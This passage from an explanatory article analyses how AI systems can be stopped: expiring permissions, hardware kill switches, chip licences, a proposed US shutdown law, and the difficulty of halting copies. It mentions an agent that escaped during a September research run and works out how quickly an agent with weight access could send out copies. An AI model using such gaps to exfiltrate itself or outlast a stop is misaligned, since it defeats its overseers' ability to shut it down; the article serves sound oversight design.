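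It's hard to say how much time Control Room would have saved in September. If the monitor had triggered the stop as soon as it raised the alert, the run could have ended within about 16 minutes of the agent getting out. Delivering the order faster would have made little difference if the decision had still been left to people who weren't sure what to do.

### Permission that expires unless renewed

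If the network fails or the control service crashes, a stop order may never arrive, and the model keeps running. An expiring permission avoids this problem because the model stops unless the permission is renewed.

Control Room's cached answers already work much like expiring permissions. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as saying that if an error or a malicious actor takes the service down, "all inference requests will be denied" until it works again. When OpenAI announced Control Room, this rule already applied to research jobs with its most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to its other research jobs within days.

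Let L be the time for which a permission is valid and e the time the system needs to end its work once the permission has expired. If the controller stops renewing the permission, the system stops within

T ≤ L + e.

This limit applies even if no message gets through, but only if the device that enforces the permission works correctly and has a clock that the model can't change. If an attacker controls that device, neither an order nor an expiry date will help.

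The length of L determines how often the system stops by mistake. Suppose permissions last 30 seconds and the engine tries to renew them every 10 seconds, so three attempts in a row have to fail before the work stops. If each attempt fails independently with a probability of 0.1%, the chance that three particular attempts all fail is

0.001³ = one in a billion.

But failures are rarely independent. A five-minute outage of the control service would make every attempt fail. If it left 10,000 GPUs idle for that time, about 833 GPU-hours would be lost. A training job could lose more if a timeout elsewhere in its software killed it during the pause.

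With permissions that last ten minutes, work could continue through most short outages, but stopping it could take up to ten minutes. An operator can avoid some of this trade-off by also sending a direct order to stop, which works quickly when the network is functioning. If the network is down, the permission's expiry still limits the delay.

The cost of a false stop also affects how soon people should be willing to act. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, H the harm that a stop would prevent and F the cost of stopping by mistake. Stopping is worthwhile if

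p × H > (1 − p) × F.

If H is $10 million and F is $50,000, stopping is worthwhile when p exceeds 0.5%. If pausing the model without losing its work reduces F to $5,000, the threshold falls to 0.05%. A good pause mechanism may therefore save far more time than its speed alone would, because people can use it before they are sure something is wrong.

False stops do more harm when people depend on the model's output. Interrupting an experiment for an hour mainly wastes computing time, but a vehicle that suddenly loses its vision model needs another way to stop safely. OpenAI uses Control Room only for research. The company says the separate systems that serve its customers are more centralised and already have ways to take models down, but Diario TI notes that OpenAI hasn't said how long this takes.

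### Stops that don't depend on the server's software

Control Room and most of the GPU mechanisms rely on software that a capable attacker might alter. In September 2025, TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reported that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wanted kill switches built into the hardware of AI clusters.

The Indian Express lists NVIDIA, Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the companies that have worked on kill switches since then. NVIDIA says that its Sentry (2026) acts from a separate processor within milliseconds. A separate processor can keep working when someone has compromised the server's main operating system.

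However, a cut-off time of a few milliseconds may not be a blocking delay. If a separate processor cuts a server's network connection, an agent on that server can no longer reach other computers, but the GPU can still finish its running kernel and the work queued behind it. A model whose tools are on the same server can also keep using them. If the cut separates the GPUs of a model that spans several servers, the model stops producing tokens, but its collective kernels still occupy the SMs.

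Cutting the network may matter more for containing an agent than stopping the GPU, because stopping the GPU doesn't end a program that the agent has already started on another machine. An operator might need to do both, since cutting the network doesn't free the GPU.

Another proposal is to put an expiring permission into the AI chip itself. The chip would work like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a public key in the chip, which lets the chip check digital signatures but not create them.
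2. An authority issues a signed licence for that particular chip, valid for a certain time or amount of computing.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works.
4. When the licence runs out, the chip refuses to work or slows down until it receives a new one.

The chip also needs a counter that nobody can reset, or its owner could reuse an old licence. The chip doesn't need a constant connection, so this method could work in a data centre that the authority can't reach over the network.

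The length of the licence sets the longest possible delay before a chip stops. A 30-day licence would eventually stop a chip whose owner ignored an order, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that could do damage within an hour. A one-minute licence would stop the chip sooner, but a short failure of the licensing service could shut down every chip that relied on it. A mistake or a stolen signing key would also affect far more people than a fault in one company's control system.

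*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) considers technical measures that could let governments jointly halt dangerous AI development and deployment. For a halt on that scale, it matters little whether a kernel takes 0.2 ms or 60 ms to leave a GPU. Governments would first need to know where the chips are and be able to check whether they have stopped.

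### Who could order a shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, would require developers of powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down. It would also let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee, and so had no legal force, when The Next Web reported on it in early September.

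A government order would add to the total time, because the company has to discover and report the incident, officials have to decide what to do, and the company then has to carry out their order. In a fast-moving incident, the company's own staff could usually act much sooner. A legal power to order a shutdown is more useful when the company doesn't want to stop, or when the danger is likely to last for days.

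Any legal time limit would need to specify when the clock starts and what counts as stopped. A company could meet a one-minute limit that starts with the order to the control system and ends when the model stops producing output. But in the September run, the same company would have missed even a two-hour limit that started with the alert. A limit that also required all processes to end and all GPU memory to be free would be harder to meet.

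Regulators would also need records to check these times. The Next Web reported that OpenAI didn't send the logs of the July incident to Congress and that Congressman Greg Casar called this refusal deeply concerning. Without logs, outsiders have to rely on the company's account of when it noticed the problem and when the model stopped.

The European Commission's AI Office has had powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can request measures as strong as withdrawing a model from the EU market. Withdrawal ends the model's availability to customers there, but doesn't necessarily stop the developer from running it internally or elsewhere.

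### Copies, backups and services that depend on the model

A local shutdown can be simple. If a model runs on known servers that the operator controls, the operator can refuse its requests, kill its processes or, as a last resort, cut the power. Stopping a research run inside one company is similar. The September run lasted so long because an automatic stop failed and people were unsure what to do. There is no report of difficulty stopping the GPUs themselves.

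Shutting down every copy of a model is much harder. An agent with access to the weights and an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second could send out a copy of a model with 80 GB of weights in 64 seconds, nearly twice the 35 seconds that a Control Room stop can take. In two and a half hours, it could send about 140 copies. Stopping the original would not stop those copies, so preventing access to the weights matters more than stopping the GPU work faster.

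When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them. The developer can stop its own servers and remove the download, but it can't recall copies that other people have already made.

Backups are a smaller problem because a stored file doesn't run by itself. But a cluster manager may restart a killed job from a checkpoint, so the operator has to cancel the job and prevent other systems from loading the backup. Deleting the backups makes an accidental restart less likely, but it also removes evidence that investigators might need and makes it much harder to recover from a mistaken stop.

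Other companies may also have built products on the model. They can stop their own software from using it, but only the model's operator can shut it down for everyone. The operator may hesitate if a shutdown would cause hospitals or other important services to fail. Customers can reduce this problem by preparing a fallback, such as a simpler model or a manual procedure, and testing it before an emergency.
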